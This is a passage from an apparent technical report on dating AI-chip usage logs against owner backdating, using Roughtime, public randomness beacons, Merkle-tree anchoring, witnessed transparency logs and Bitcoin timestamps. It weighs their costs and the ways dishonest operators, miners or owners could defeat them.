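2. It sends server A the nonce H(log head ‖ rand).
3. It asks servers B and C with chained nonces, then goes through all three again.
4. It writes the six requests, answers and random values into entry 41.

A's time is a latest-time bound for entry 40. B's and C's times are too, because their answers depend on A's. The same times are earliest-time bounds for entry 41 because it contains the answers, as with a copied RFC 3161 token. If the chip repeats the procedure every hour, each entry falls between two rounds of answers.

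In the running example, the chip does the covered work on 3 July at 10:00 and the owner's false clock dates the record 29 June. If entry 39 contains answers from 09:00 on 3 July, and the next round at 10:05 covers entry 40, the record must have been made between 09:00 and 10:05 on 3 July, give or take a few seconds, so the 29 June date cannot be right.

If the owner instead cuts the network connection from 29 June to 3 July, the verifier has to treat the record as new, just as it does when an RFC 3161 token is missing.

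Roughtime adds a negligible amount of data compared with the log itself. In Ladd and Dansarie's sample, a request is 1,036 bytes and an answer is 416. With the random values, a round of six requests and answers takes about 9 kilobytes, or 214 kilobytes a day if the chip asks every hour.

Roughtime's benefit over RFC 3161 tokens is also fairly small. A chip can copy tokens into its log too, and Riechert points out that clients can query RFC 3161 authorities in sequence. Roughtime adds a standard way to chain the answers and report a contradiction, and a start-up procedure that doesn't depend on knowing the date. RFC 3161 has commercial authorities and the backing of EU law.

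Chaining makes it harder for an owner to benefit from bribing a server. Suppose the owner pays B to sign 29 June on 3 July. If the chip has already received an honest answer from A, B's answer contradicts it, and the log contains proof that one of them signed a wrong time. As with tokens from three authorities, the verifier can use the middle time, which will be 3 July.

An owner can get a false date past this check only if all three servers give false times, or two of them if the verifier uses only the middle time. Since the chip chooses servers at random, the owner could try to steer the choice by blocking the honest servers. If the owner has bribed the operators of three of the eight servers on the list, the chance that a random draw picks exactly those three is 1 in 56. An owner who can make the chip draw repeatedly would need about 56 attempts on average to get those three, so the firmware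 should log each draw before it sends the first request.

### Weaknesses that the designers acknowledge

Ladd and Dansarie say that a client needs at least three working servers run by different parties. For a usage log, the operators must also be independent of the chip's owner. A large AI company could easily run a few Roughtime servers under other names, so the verifier, not the owner, must choose the servers on the chip's list.

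The protocol contains no procedure for that decision. Ladd and Dansarie define file formats for server lists and malfeasance reports. They call maintaining the lists and judging the reports "essential for security", but leave both tasks to others. They suggest an online forum could act as a court. In the ballot on their draft, Roman Danyliw, a member of the steering group that approves internet standards, objected that it wasn't clear what implementers should do with this advice.

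A chip regulator would have to write these rules itself. That may be easier than writing them for the internet at large, since the regulator can choose a handful of servers, require their operators to keep logs, and decide who investigates a contradiction. It would also need a rule for records whose times depend on a server it later removes from the list.

Someone who steals a delegated key can use it even after it expires to sign answers dated within its validity period, and a client can't tell that the signatures are new. If a key is valid from 9 June to 16 July, the thief could wait until July or the following year and still sign an answer dated 29 June, which is what an owner needs to backdate a record. Ladd and Dansarie's defence is to query several servers. Operators could also delete each delegated key as soon as they replace it, although a client can't check that they have.

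Roughtime supports only one signature method, Ed25519, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. An attacker could then work out a server's long-term private key from its public key and forge answers with any date. Ladd and Dansarie expect the protocol to need a new version before such computers exist. A new version would protect new answers, but someone would have to renew the old ones before Ed25519 is broken, as with RFC 3161 tokens. Todd planned to renew Roughtime answers in OpenTimestamps by timestamping them through the Bitcoin blockchain, so that people could check them after the servers' keys had expired.

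The rule for retrying failed requests could also leave gaps in a usage log. To protect servers from overload, Ladd and Dansarie recommend that a client wait one second after the first failure and multiply the wait by 1.5 after each further failure, up to a day. If an owner blocked the network for three days, the chip would fail about 30 times and then try only once a day. Its log could lack a fresh time for up to another day after the network came back. A regulator would probably want a shorter maximum wait.

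### Status and servers in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted Roughtime as a working-group draft in January 2020. A security reviewer rated version 15 "Not Ready" in January 2026, according to the record of Ladd and Dansarie's draft. Four versions later, on 17 March 2026, the steering group approved it as an Experimental RFC, according to the notice forwarded by McDonald (2026), *Document Action*. "Experimental" means that the IETF wants experience with the protocol before considering it as a standard. Ladd and Dansarie say that maintaining server lists and handling reports, in particular, need to be tried out.

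By the end of March, Ladd and Dansarie's text had been approved and was with the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for release. In late August the IETF's site still listed it as an active draft, so it had no RFC number by then. It may have been published since.

Few organisations run Roughtime servers. Alex Marti answered April's (2025) question on the protocol's mailing list, *Up-to-date list of Roughtime servers?*, with seven running servers and an estimate of which version of the draft each one used. Marti thought that an eighth, roughtime.se, had gone offline. Its maintainer, Dansarie, replied in January 2026 that it had never been down, but that it ignores requests in older formats and can't be reached through one large network. Tanner Ryan announced an update to time.txryan.com in April 2026, according to the mailing list's index (Google Groups, *proto-roughtime*).

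| Operator | Servers | Draft version | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| int08h | 1 | About 14 | November 2025 |
| Ilimit | 2 | About 14 | November 2025 |
| Cloudflare | 1 | About 11 | November 2025 |
| Netnod | 2 | About 7 | November 2025 |
| Marcus Dansarie | 1 | 12 and later | January 2026 |
| Tanner Ryan | 1 | All, up to 19 | April 2026 |

Dansarie said that the format changed with version 12, so a chip with up-to-date firmware could probably rely on only four of these operators. That is one more than the minimum, which leaves little room to choose operators at random. Dansarie also works for Netnod, so if Netnod updated its servers, a cautious verifier might not count Dansarie and Netnod as independent operators.

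McDonald describes Roughtime as already widely deployed in cloud and content-delivery networks, but Cloudflare is the only large cloud or content-delivery company on Marti's list. Alex MR (2022) reports in *Current existing servers and their versions* that Google's server stopped responding in the summer of 2022. Marti had heard that people at Google planned to run one again once the protocol was more stable.

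Marti's list also gives the same public key for int08h's and Ryan's servers, which is probably a copying mistake. A chip that used this list would reject every answer from one of the two. The same mistake in an official list would reduce the number of usable operators from four to three.

A regulator that wanted to use Roughtime for usage records would therefore probably have to set up its own servers or pay several organisations to do so. int08h's *roughenough-protocol* is part of a free software package that includes a server, a client, and a web server that collects malfeasance reports. The server can keep its keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device like those timestamping authorities use.

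## Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes the same number to everyone, so a chip can use it without sending a request. With Roughtime or an RFC 3161 authority, the chip has to send a request and wait for the answer. Including a beacon's number in a log entry establishes the earliest time the entry could have been written.

Bonneau, in *Bitcoin as a source of verifiable public randomness*, defines a beacon as a source that anybody can sample after time t and nobody can predict before t. To date a usage record, a beacon needs three properties:

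- Nobody can predict a value before its publication.
- The operator publishes each value at a known time.
- Anyone can check later which value belonged to which time.

Unlike a lottery, a usage log does not need a beacon value that nobody can influence. Even a biased value is evidence of the date, as long as nobody knew it in advance.

### The NIST beacon

NIST has run a public beacon since September 2013 and switched to its current format in 2018. NIST still calls the service, which publishes one value a minute, a prototype. Each publication is a "pulse" with 21 fields, which Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*. The beacon makes the pulse for 3 July, 10:00, roughly as follows:

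1. After 09:58, its computer draws random bits from at least two independent hardware generators and hashes them together. The result is the "local random value" for 10:00.
2. It puts the hash of this value into the 09:59 pulse. The beacon has now committed to the value without revealing it.
3. For the 10:00 pulse, it assembles the time, the pulse number, the local random value, the outputs of several earlier pulses and the commitment for 10:01.
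4. A separate hardware security module, which holds the private key, signs all of this.
5. The computer hashes the signed data. This hash is the 512-bit output, or beacon value.

The computer must not release the pulse before 10:00:00. If it hasn't done so by 10:00:15, it must skip that pulse and leave a gap.

Each pulse contains the output of the one before, so the pulses form a hash chain like the chip's own log. Each also contains the first output of the current hour, day, month and year, so a verifier can link two pulses 50 years apart by checking fewer than 200 pulses instead of 26 million.

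The chain does not show when NIST generated a pulse. Kelsey and colleagues list several "promises" that outsiders can't check, including that the beacon neither generates nor releases values early. They also describe how an attacker who controls the beacon's clock could break these promises. The attacker could make the clock run fast, so that unmodified software generates a whole day's pulses in an hour. They could then copy the pulses, hold back their publication, and slow the clock until it matches real time again, without the operators or users noticing.

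Malicious software inside the beacon could replace the random bits with an encrypted counter. The resulting local random values would look random, but anyone with the encryption key could calculate them years ahead. To compute the finished outputs in advance too, the software would need the signatures early. Four days of pulses need only 5,760 signatures, which a security module that signs 100 times a second could produce in about a minute.

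Kelsey and colleagues propose that the beacon occasionally include a value from an outside source, such as another beacon. Nobody can calculate later pulses until the outside value is known. If NIST did this every midnight, an insider could know the outputs at most a day ahead. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* makes such outside values optional.

### drand and threshold signatures

drand is a beacon that several organisations run together, so that no single one of them knows a value early. They call themselves the League of Entropy. Each drand value comes from a signature that no member can make alone. drand's *Concepts* gives the procedure:

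1. The members run a joint set-up that gives each of them a share of a private key. Nobody ever holds the whole key, but everyone knows the matching public key.
2. At the start of each round, every member signs the round number with its share and sends this partial signature to the others.
3. Whoever has collected enough partial signatures combines them into one full signature. The number needed is the threshold, which must be more than half the members.
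4. The SHA-256 hash of the full signature is the 256-bit beacon value.

A small example shows why a group smaller than the threshold learns nothing about the key. Suppose the threshold is two and the private key is 5. The set-up picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives the members the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two members could draw the line and read off the key. A single member could not, because a line through one point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of 12, the set-up uses a curve that takes 12 points to determine. The same arithmetic works on partial signatures, so the members can make the full signature without ever assembling the key. According to Cloudflare's drand documentation, the result is the same whichever members contribute.

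The signature method, BLS, allows only one valid signature for each message and key, so the group can't try several signatures and publish the one it likes best.

drand (2023) announced its current fast network, quicknet, which publishes a value every 3 seconds. An older network publishes one every 30 seconds. In quicknet the members sign only the round number, so a verifier can check a single value without any of the earlier ones. The signature takes up 48 bytes.

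The round number also gives the scheduled time. If a network started at 00:00 on 1 July and produced a value every 3 seconds, round 69,601 would be scheduled for 10:00 on 3 July. When too many members go offline, the network stops and later produces the missed rounds in quick succession. Because those values come out late, the earliest-time bound is weaker but still true.

In October 2023, quicknet's threshold was 12 of 22 nodes, the computers that hold the shares. If each node independently had a 10% chance of being controlled by an attacker, the chance that at least 12 were would be about one in four million, compared with 10% for a beacon with a single operator.

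The nodes are not fully independent. According to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, 15 organisations run the network, and the League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* lists three nodes that belong to one company, Protocol Labs. Fewer than 12 organisations might therefore be enough to reach a threshold of 12, so a verifier should count organisations rather than nodes.

### Bitcoin block hashes

Bitcoin keeps its transactions in a chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete for a reward by varying the next block's contents until its hash starts with enough zeros. One succeeds every ten minutes on average. Nobody knows the hash until someone finds the block, so the hash can serve as a beacon value.

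According to *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025), a block contains at least as many unpredictable bits as its hash has leading zero bits, which was about 76. The chance of guessing a block in advance is then at most about 1 in 10^22, which is much higher than for a 256-bit value but still negligible.

Miners can influence the hash by throwing away a block they don't like and trying again. Pierrot and Wesolowski (2017), in *Malleability of the blockchain's entropy*, calculated what this achieves. If a miner has a share α of the computing power and wants an outcome that would normally have probability μ, discarding unwanted blocks raises the probability to

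P = μ / (1 − α(1 − μ)).

Without manipulation, a single bit has a 0.5 probability of taking the value a miner wants. A Bitcoin miner with a quarter of the network's computing power can raise this to 0.57 by giving up a seventh of a block reward on average, about $7,600 at 2017 prices. If the miner also tries to displace other miners' blocks, the probability rises to about 0.6, at a cost of $53,000. With a day's head start, the miner can reach 0.74.

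*Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) found the same effect in Ethereum, another blockchain, which then used mining. Miners with 10% of the mining power could get the value they wanted for a bit with probability 0.53, which agrees with the formula. Even miners with all the mining power could not choose the whole hash.

*Bitcoin Beacon* (Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman, 2016) proves that a miner with unlimited money and a share p of the mining power can bias any bit derived from the Bitcoin blockchain by at least p/12. If the attacker's budget is limited, combining many blocks can make the bias as small as the user likes.

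These costs matter to a verifier who uses block hashes to choose which chips to inspect, because an owner could pay miners to steer the choice. They hardly matter for dating records, because a miner could help an owner prepare a record several days early only by knowing a hash that far ahead. The miner could mine blocks in secret, but the network drops a secret branch that is shorter than the public one. In a day, a miner with a quarter of the computing power finds about 36 blocks and the rest of the network finds about 108. Keeping a secret branch ahead of the public one for days would take more than half of all the computing power.

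Block hashes have less reliable publication times than the NIST and drand beacons, which publish on a fixed schedule and are therefore better suited to a usage log. The gap between blocks is random and exceeds an hour about once every three days, and the miner who finds a block sets its timestamp.

### What has to be true

Suppose a log entry contains the beacon value for 3 July, 09:59. The verifier concludes that the entry did not exist before then. This relies on three premises:

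1. The value was unpredictable, so the owner could not have had it before 09:59.
2. The value was in the entry when the chip hashed and signed it.
3. The archive gives the right publication time for the value.

A beacon value proves that an entry was written after the value's release only if nobody could get the value early. On 28 June, a beacon operator could give the chip's owner the value for 3 July, and the owner could have the chip write a false entry for that day that would pass every check. The NIST beacon's computer normally has the finished output less than a minute before release, which makes no difference to a verifier who tolerates an error of an hour. The danger is an operator or intruder who gets values days ahead.

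A leak of future beacon values helps only with postdating, since backdating uses old values, which are already public. An AI company that wants to avoid the permit rule therefore has little reason to bribe a beacon operator. It would gain more by bribing a timestamping authority, which could sign a false latest time for a record's creation.

drand's *Security Model* states that a colluding group that reaches the threshold can derive every value in the chain, although it can't change any of them. A smaller group learns nothing about future values.

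drand's main defence is resharing, in which the members replace their shares while the public key stays the same. An attacker then has to collect enough shares before the next replacement. But if the attacker succeeds even once, resharing doesn't help any more, because the underlying private key is still the same. Former members could also reconstruct the key if enough of them had kept their old shares. The network would have to start again with a new key, and it might not know that it needed to.

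If an owner feeds the chip an old beacon value, it is still true that the record was made after that value was published, but that time is too early to be useful. Firmware can refuse any value older than the last one it logged, although this doesn't stop an owner who delivers every value late.

The chip's owner can't make up a beacon value, because the chip and the verifier can check the value's signature. The chip should log the round number and signature along with the value, so that a verifier can check a drand value using only the public key and the network's schedule, even if every archive is offline.

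Someone who stole NIST's signing key and controlled its database could rewrite past pulses and sign the new versions. A verifier can guard against this by saving one pulse a day. If someone later changed an older pulse, the chain would no longer lead to the saved ones.

### Guessing a value or getting it early

The chance of guessing a 256-bit value on the first try is 1 in 2^256, or about 10^−77. An owner could make more than one guess at a future drand value, because anyone can check a guess against drand's public key. Bitcoin's miners compute about 10^20 hashes a second when a block's hash must begin with 76 zero bits. Guessing at that rate for a thousand years would succeed with probability about 10^−47.

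Calculating drand's private key from its public key would be easier than guessing. The best known methods need roughly 2^120 steps, or about 300 million years at the same rate. A large quantum computer could find the key much faster, and anyone with the key could compute all future values. As of April 2026, Cloudflare still listed a quantum-resistant version as something the project would like to investigate. NIST's beacon gets its values from hardware generators, so a quantum computer could forge its signatures but not predict its output.

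There are no published figures on how often beacon operators leak values. Even if the chance were only one in a million a year, a leak would be about 10^71 times as likely as guessing a 256-bit value correctly on the first try. A 512-bit value therefore gives a usage log no practical advantage over a 256-bit one.

Using two independent beacons greatly reduces the risk that the chip's owner learns the values early. If each beacon had a 1% chance of leaking its value to the owner, the chance of both leaking would be 1 in 10,000. The chip can put both values in the same entry, and the verifier can use the earlier of the two publication times. The entry cannot have been made before that time as long as at least one beacon kept its value secret until publication. Kelsey and colleagues describe a more elaborate way to combine beacons, using the commitments in each pulse, but that method is meant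 to stop one beacon from influencing the combined value.

The University of Colorado runs another candidate, CURBy, which gets its randomness from measurements of photons. According to Help Net Security's *CURBy*, the beacon publishes 512-bit values and links every step of their production with hashes, so outsiders can trace where the bits came from. This makes it harder to secretly replace the random source with a counter, though the university could still leak a value before publishing it. Rival states could also each run their own beacon, as they could with timestamping authorities.

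### Delivery to an isolated data centre

Chips in an offline data centre can't send a nonce to Roughtime or a hash to a timestamping authority. They can still use a beacon, because the information only has to travel inwards. A guard could carry the latest value in on a memory stick, or the data centre could receive it by radio or through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction.

Beacon values are small. For a quicknet value, a chip needs only the 48-byte signature and the 8-byte round number, and it can compute the rest. Someone could type the signature by hand as 96 hexadecimal characters. A full NIST pulse is about 1.4 kilobytes if the beacon signs with a 4096-bit RSA key. One copy of either is enough for every chip in the building.

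The chip checks the signature itself, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the guard or the memory stick. The manufacturer can store drand's 96-byte public key in the firmware, and that key stays valid when members join or leave. The owner can delay or skip a delivery, but can't substitute a value the beacon never published.

Delivering beacon values one way also protects the owner's secrets. Roughtime servers and timestamping authorities can see when requests arrive, and frequent requests might reveal how busy a site is. A beacon operator doesn't need to know who uses the values, and learns nothing about a data centre that has them delivered by hand.

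More frequent deliveries of beacon values to the chip give a more precise bound on how early an entry could have been created. With one delivery each morning, the chip can show that an afternoon entry did not exist before that day.

The firmware also needs a way to accept new beacons. drand launched a network called fastnet in March 2023, found that its signatures did not follow the technical standard, and replaced it with quicknet that August. It planned to shut fastnet down in early 2024. After that, a chip with only fastnet's key would have had no usable beacon. As with the list of Roughtime servers, the owner must not control the list of beacons, because the owner could then add its own beacon and calculate the values in advance. The verifier can sign each update, and the guard can carry it in with the day's value.

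## Periodic anchoring of the log with outside parties

A beacon value from outside the data centre shows the earliest time a record containing it could have been made. To show the latest time, the data centre has to send data to a party the owner doesn't control. The log head is the most compact choice, because its 32 bytes cover every earlier entry. The recipient could be a timestamping authority under RFC 3161, a server that the verifier runs, a public log or a blockchain.

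If each of 100,000 chips sent its own log head every hour, the recipient would get about 28 messages a second. Combining the log heads in a Merkle tree reduces this to one message an hour.

### One tree for 100,000 chips

An hourly anchor at 10:00 could work like this:

1. Each chip signs its log head and serial number and sends them to an aggregator, a server that may stand in the same data centre.
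2. The aggregator combines the signed heads into a Merkle tree with a single root.
3. It sends the root to the outside party, which signs the root together with the time.
4. The aggregator gives each chip this signed receipt and an inclusion proof, which is the list of hashes that lead from that chip's head to the root.
5. The chip recomputes the root, checks the signature, and writes the proof and the receipt into its next log entry.

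Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so 16 levels have room for 65,536 chips and 17 levels for 131,072. A tree for 100,000 chips therefore needs 17 levels. A proof contains one 32-byte hash per level, 544 bytes in total, plus the chip's position in the tree. Hourly proofs take up 13 kilobytes a day on each chip. The outside party stores a 32-byte root and the time every hour, and a year of roots takes up 280 kilobytes, not counting the times.

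Doubling the fleet adds only 32 bytes to each proof. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, Todd timestamped 750 million files with Merkle trees. A single tree over that many files would have 30 levels.

The owner can run the aggregator, because an aggregator can't produce a path from a new log head to an old root. Todd makes this point about OpenTimestamps, where the worst an aggregator can do is go offline. An owner could still leave a chip out of the tree, but that chip's log would lack a receipt for the hour.

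The verifier should give each chip a fixed place in the tree, so that each root commits to exactly one log head per chip. Otherwise an owner who had extracted a chip's key could enter two versions of that chip's log in different places and decide later which one to show.

Every proof also contains the hash of the neighbouring chip's entry. If that chip belongs to a competitor and its hash hasn't changed since the last hour, the chip has probably been idle. Todd describes mixing a random number into each entry to keep neighbours from guessing one another's data. Using a fresh random number every hour would also hide whether a log had changed.

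Because each receipt goes into the chip's log, hourly anchors place every record within an hour, just as hourly Roughtime answers do.

### Who receives the root

The candidates differ in whom the verifier has to trust and in how exactly they fix the time:

| Recipient | What the verifier relies on | Wait for evidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own server | Its own clock and records | Under a second | About a second |
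| Public log with independent witnesses | Enough honest witnesses | Seconds | About a second |
| Bitcoin, through OpenTimestamps | Honest miners with most of the computing power | A few hours | Two to three hours |

A regulator that receives the roots on its own server doesn't have to trust anyone else for the time. But a court or a foreign government would have to trust the regulator. Rival states could each run a server, as with timestamping authorities. The owner would also need signed receipts to defend itself if the regulator lost a root or denied receiving it.

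### Public logs and the split view

Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* describes Certificate Transparency, the system that exposed WoSign's backdated certificates, as on its way to becoming critical infrastructure. CT logs do not accept usage records, so a chip regulator would need a separate log of the same type.

The deadline for adding usage records could also be shorter than the one for certificate logs. A certificate log first signs a promise to include a new certificate and may add it later. Chromium's *Recognized Logs*, an informational list for Google's browser, gives a maximum delay of 24 hours for Google's 2024 log. Until the certificate is added, the public has only the operator's signed promise.

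The operator of a log can also cheat by showing different data to different parties. A-SIT, an Austrian IT security centre, calls this a split-view attack.

An owner who has extracted a chip's signing key can do the same with a usage log. Suppose two versions are identical up to 28 June, but version A records covered work on 29 June and version B records the chip as idle that day. The owner anchors both on 29 June. If the owner then does the work on 3 July without a permit, it can show version A to the regulator and version B to a customer who was told that the chip was idle in June. Each version has valid signatures, an unbroken hash chain and a timely anchor.

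A blockchain or an ordinary timestamping authority will timestamp any hash it receives, so neither prevents someone from timestamping two conflicting versions of a log. Todd gives the example of a disputed chat log. Someone who had known which words would matter could have timestamped two conflicting versions at the time.

If an operator shows the regulator and the customer different versions of the log, the two can discover this by comparing the log heads they hold. Two different heads with the same number of entries and valid signatures from the same key prove that the key's holder kept two logs. Such comparisons, called gossip, work only after the fact and only if the parties make them. Sigsum, a public logging system, therefore uses witnesses to build the check into the log.

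A witness is an independent server that remembers the latest head of each log and signs a new head only if it extends the old one. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* defines the exchange. Suppose a log of hourly roots has grown from 4,000 entries to 4,001:

1. The log's operator sends the witness the new head, the old size of 4,000, and a consistency proof, which is a short list of hashes showing that the first 4,000 entries are unchanged.
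2. The witness compares the old size with the size of the last head that it signed for this log. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record.
3. It checks the consistency proof. If the proof fails, it refuses to sign, and it may keep the request as evidence.
4. It stores the new head and then returns its own signature with the current time.

If the owner later submits a different version with 4,001 entries, the witness will refuse it. The witness never receives the entries themselves, and the consistency proof is at most 63 hashes, or about 2 kilobytes.

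An owner could show one version of the log to some witnesses and a different version to others. Suppose there are n witnesses and the verifier requires signatures from k of them. Two versions would need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the verifier requires four signatures out of five, the owner needs three dishonest witnesses. If it requires three out of five, the owner needs only one. Requiring four out of five also allows one witness to be offline. The regulator and the customer must use the same list of witnesses, because an owner could otherwise satisfy each list with a different version.

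*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) applies this to private logs, which makes it the closest published design to an anchored usage log. It is an early draft, submitted to the IETF in August 2026, and covers signed records in general rather than AI chips. The operator keeps the log and sends witnesses only a "checkpoint", a signed message with the log's size, a commitment to its contents, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint. Publishing checkpoints is optional, but an operator who starts must declare the longest interval between them, so a missing checkpoint is detectable.

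Mih does not count a witness that the operator runs, since it is only another copy. A service that timestamps a checkpoint without comparing it to the previous one proves when the checkpoint existed, but not that the log has a single history. Witnesses also can't show that the operator has no other log. For AI chips, Shavit's registry could partly address this by tying each log to one chip from the day of sale.

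Several of the public witnesses were still test services in 2026. transparency.dev lists staging witnesses run by Google's team and a production version in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a testing witness that is available until December 2029 and limited to ten requests a second. That limit is too low for 100,000 chips each submitting a head every hour, but ample for one root. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its server "has decent odds of encountering bugs". A regulator could try out the protocol on these servers, but would need firmer commitments before penalising anyone for a missing signature.

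### Bitcoin's block times and OpenTimestamps

A blockchain lets the verifier avoid choosing an authority or a set of witnesses. OpenTimestamps collects users' hashes, combines each second's hashes into a Merkle tree, and sends the root to a "calendar" server. The user gets a provisional proof in about a second. The calendar combines many such roots and puts the result into a Bitcoin transaction, which takes a few hours. The finished proof links the user's hash to the 80-byte header of a Bitcoin block, and anyone with a copy of the blockchain can check it without the calendar.

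The calendar provides no verifiable statement of the time, as Todd stressed in 2018, so a dishonest operator can't use it to backdate anything. But a calendar could disappear before delivering the finished proof, so the software submits each hash to two by default. OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard* lists four free calendars that rely on donations. A regulator would probably want to run its own.

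The time in the proof is the one a miner wrote into the block. According to Bitcoin's developer guide, *Block Chain*, this time must be later than the median time of the previous 11 blocks, and computers on the network reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. Older versions of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, adjusted the machine's time using the clocks of other computers on the network. Since version 27.0, Bitcoin Core has used only the machine's own time.

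For an anchor, the harmful error is a block dated too early, since it would make a new log head look old. Bitcoin requires a block's timestamp to be later than the median of the previous 11. With blocks ten minutes apart, that median is about an hour old, so a single dishonest miner can backdate a block by about an hour. *How accurate are the Bitcoin timestamps?*, a 2018 discussion among developers, points out that this rule sets no firm limit if the earlier blocks were misdated too.

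Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposes a cautious way to read these times. The verifier takes the block that contains the hash and the blocks after it, N in total, and calculates

T = (latest time written in any of the N blocks) + 2 hours.

The hash then existed by T as long as an honest miner found at least one of the N blocks. The two hours allow for honest miners whose clocks are slow. If dishonest miners have a share q of the computing power, the chance that they found all N blocks is q^N, which is 0.8% for q = 0.5 and N = 7, and 0.006% for q = 0.2 and N = 6.

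Suppose a root enters a block dated 12:10 on 3 July, and the latest time in that block and the next six is 13:15. The verifier then concludes that the root existed by 15:15. This bound is too coarse to settle a dispute about work done around midnight, but it can rule out a four-day shift.

If dishonest miners hold more than half of the computing power, Todd calls the situation hopeless, because they can reject honest blocks and advance the timestamps by only a second per block. To make a new anchor look four days old, however, they would have to hold back the timestamps for about four days in public view.

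Under BIP 54, a proposed tightening of Bitcoin's rules, the first block of each difficulty period (about two weeks) could be dated at most two hours earlier than the last block of the previous period, according to Bitcoin Magazine. In July, darosior (2026) submitted code, *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation*, that enables the new rules only on a private test network.

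An anchor can combine Bitcoin with a more precise time source. *Disposable Key Trusted Timestamping Design* (Todd, 2017) proposes this for log entries, for which Bitcoin alone is too imprecise. A trusted notary would sign the time to within about a second, and the signature would then go into the blockchain. If someone later steals the notary's key, the older signatures remain valid because the blockchain shows that they existed before the theft.

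Todd also proposes that the notary use a separate key for each short period and delete it when the period ends. A thief who stole the notary's keys on 3 July could not use them to sign for 29 June. This would close the gap in Roughtime, where an expired delegated key can still sign old dates, but it works only if the notary really deletes its keys.

### A chip that waits for an acknowledgement

With ordinary anchoring, a chip can keep working while its network link is down, and the verifier deals with the gap later. Shavit suggests a stricter option for his weight snapshots, in which the chip signs each snapshot's hash, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and may not resume work until the server acknowledges it. The acknowledgement would have to be signed and include the hash, or the owner could fake it.

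The date in the record hardly matters, because the server notes when the hash arrives. An owner could still hold the message back for, say, four days, but the hash would arrive four days late and the chip would stand idle in the meantime.

The time lost to anchoring depends on how the chips work together. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, 100,000 chips take 10,000 snapshots a day, or one every 8.6 seconds. If they are all training one model in step, each snapshot can hold up the whole run, which Shavit recognises could be expensive. Waiting 0.1 seconds for each acknowledgement would take 1,000 seconds a day, or 1.2% of the fleet's time. If the server failed, the entire run would stop within seconds. If the chips were doing separate jobs, an hour's failure would stop only about 400 of them.

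This lets whoever runs the server halt a data centre, which a rival state would be unlikely to accept. It also rules out sites with no outside connection.

A milder version would let a chip run without a receipt for, say, a day. Petrie and Aarne describe a related idea for existing chips, in which firmware occasionally requires a licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, and the regulator grants it only after auditors have received evidence of compliant use. That evidence could include an up-to-date anchor.

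### Showing a chip that a file is old

A chip can also use anchors to check a file's age, as flexHEG's three-month rule on outside data requires. Petrie and Aarne suggest that finding the file's hash in a public blockchain's history could replace an auditor's confirmation. An error of two or three hours in the blockchain's timestamp makes no difference to a three-month delay.

They don't describe how the chip would check this, and the owner controls what the chip receives. The owner could pay a miner to make one private block with an old date, then show the chip only that block. To prevent this, the firmware could require the headers of all the blocks built on top of the one with the hash. Three months of Bitcoin is about 13,000 headers, or 1 megabyte. Faking them would require repeating three months of the whole network's mining. The chip could then judge the file's age by counting blocks,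 without relying on its own clock.

### How often to anchor

An anchor fixes every log entry that came before it, but an owner who extracts the signing key can still rewrite entries made after the last anchor. Mih gives this backdating window as the declared interval plus the witness's response time.

| Interval | Longest stretch open to rewriting | Proofs per chip per day | Proofs for 100,000 chips per day |
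|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7 days | 78 bytes | 7.8 MB |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 544 bytes | 54 MB |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 13 KB | 1.3 GB |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 783 KB | 78 GB |

Suppose the owner extracts the key on 3 July. If the last anchor was on 28 June, the owner can write a new log for the days since then and date the covered work 29 June. If the chip instead anchors daily at 18:00, the earliest time the owner can claim for the work is 18:00 on 2 July. That is after the rule took effect, so the work needs a permit.

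Daily anchors at 18:00 would not catch an owner who does work just after midnight on 1 July and dates it late on 30 June. An extra anchor at midnight would, because any record missing from it would count as July work. When the verifier knows a deadline in advance, a single well-timed anchor is more useful than a month of hourly ones. Regular anchors help settle disputes over dates that nobody knew would matter.

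Network outages widen these windows, so a shorter interval does little good unless the verifier also limits the outages it will excuse.

More frequent anchors produce more gaps to examine. If one chip in a thousand missed any given anchor, a fleet of 100,000 would have 100 gaps a day with daily anchors and 2,400 with hourly ones. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips send a frequent "all OK" signal so that someone can investigate any chip that stops sending it, in case the owner has tampered with the chip. An hourly anchor could also serve as this signal, but investigators could hardly follow up 2,400 gaps a day and would have to focus on long or repeated ones.

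Anchors can also reveal when a company is using its chips heavily. Mih notes that a checkpoint discloses the log's size and how often checkpoints appear. If each chip sent its own checkpoints, an outsider could see how many entries the chip wrote between them. A sudden rise across thousands of chips might reveal the start of a large training run, and an outsider could time it much more closely from hourly checkpoints than from weekly ones. Mih allows operators to add dummy entries to hide the count.

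The fleet-wide tree removes most of this problem. If every chip sends a head on schedule, even when idle, the outsider receives one 32-byte root an hour regardless of what the chips are doing. Shortening the interval then reveals nothing more. The owner's aggregator sees the individual heads, but the owner already knows how busy its chips are.

A data centre without a network connection can still anchor its logs if somebody carries the root out. A guard could copy the 32-byte root by hand once a day as 64 hexadecimal characters, and bring the signed receipt back in with the next day's beacon value. A compromised aggregator could hide secrets in the root, but at 32 bytes a day it would take about 85,000 years to leak a gigabyte.

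## How far a record can still be shifted when the methods are combined

A chip that logs a beacon value and anchors its log once a day fixes the time of each record to within about a day. The chip's own counter can narrow this to minutes, because it measures the time from the beacon value to each entry and from the entry to the anchor. The counter doesn't need to track the date.

### Adding the chip's counter to the two bounds

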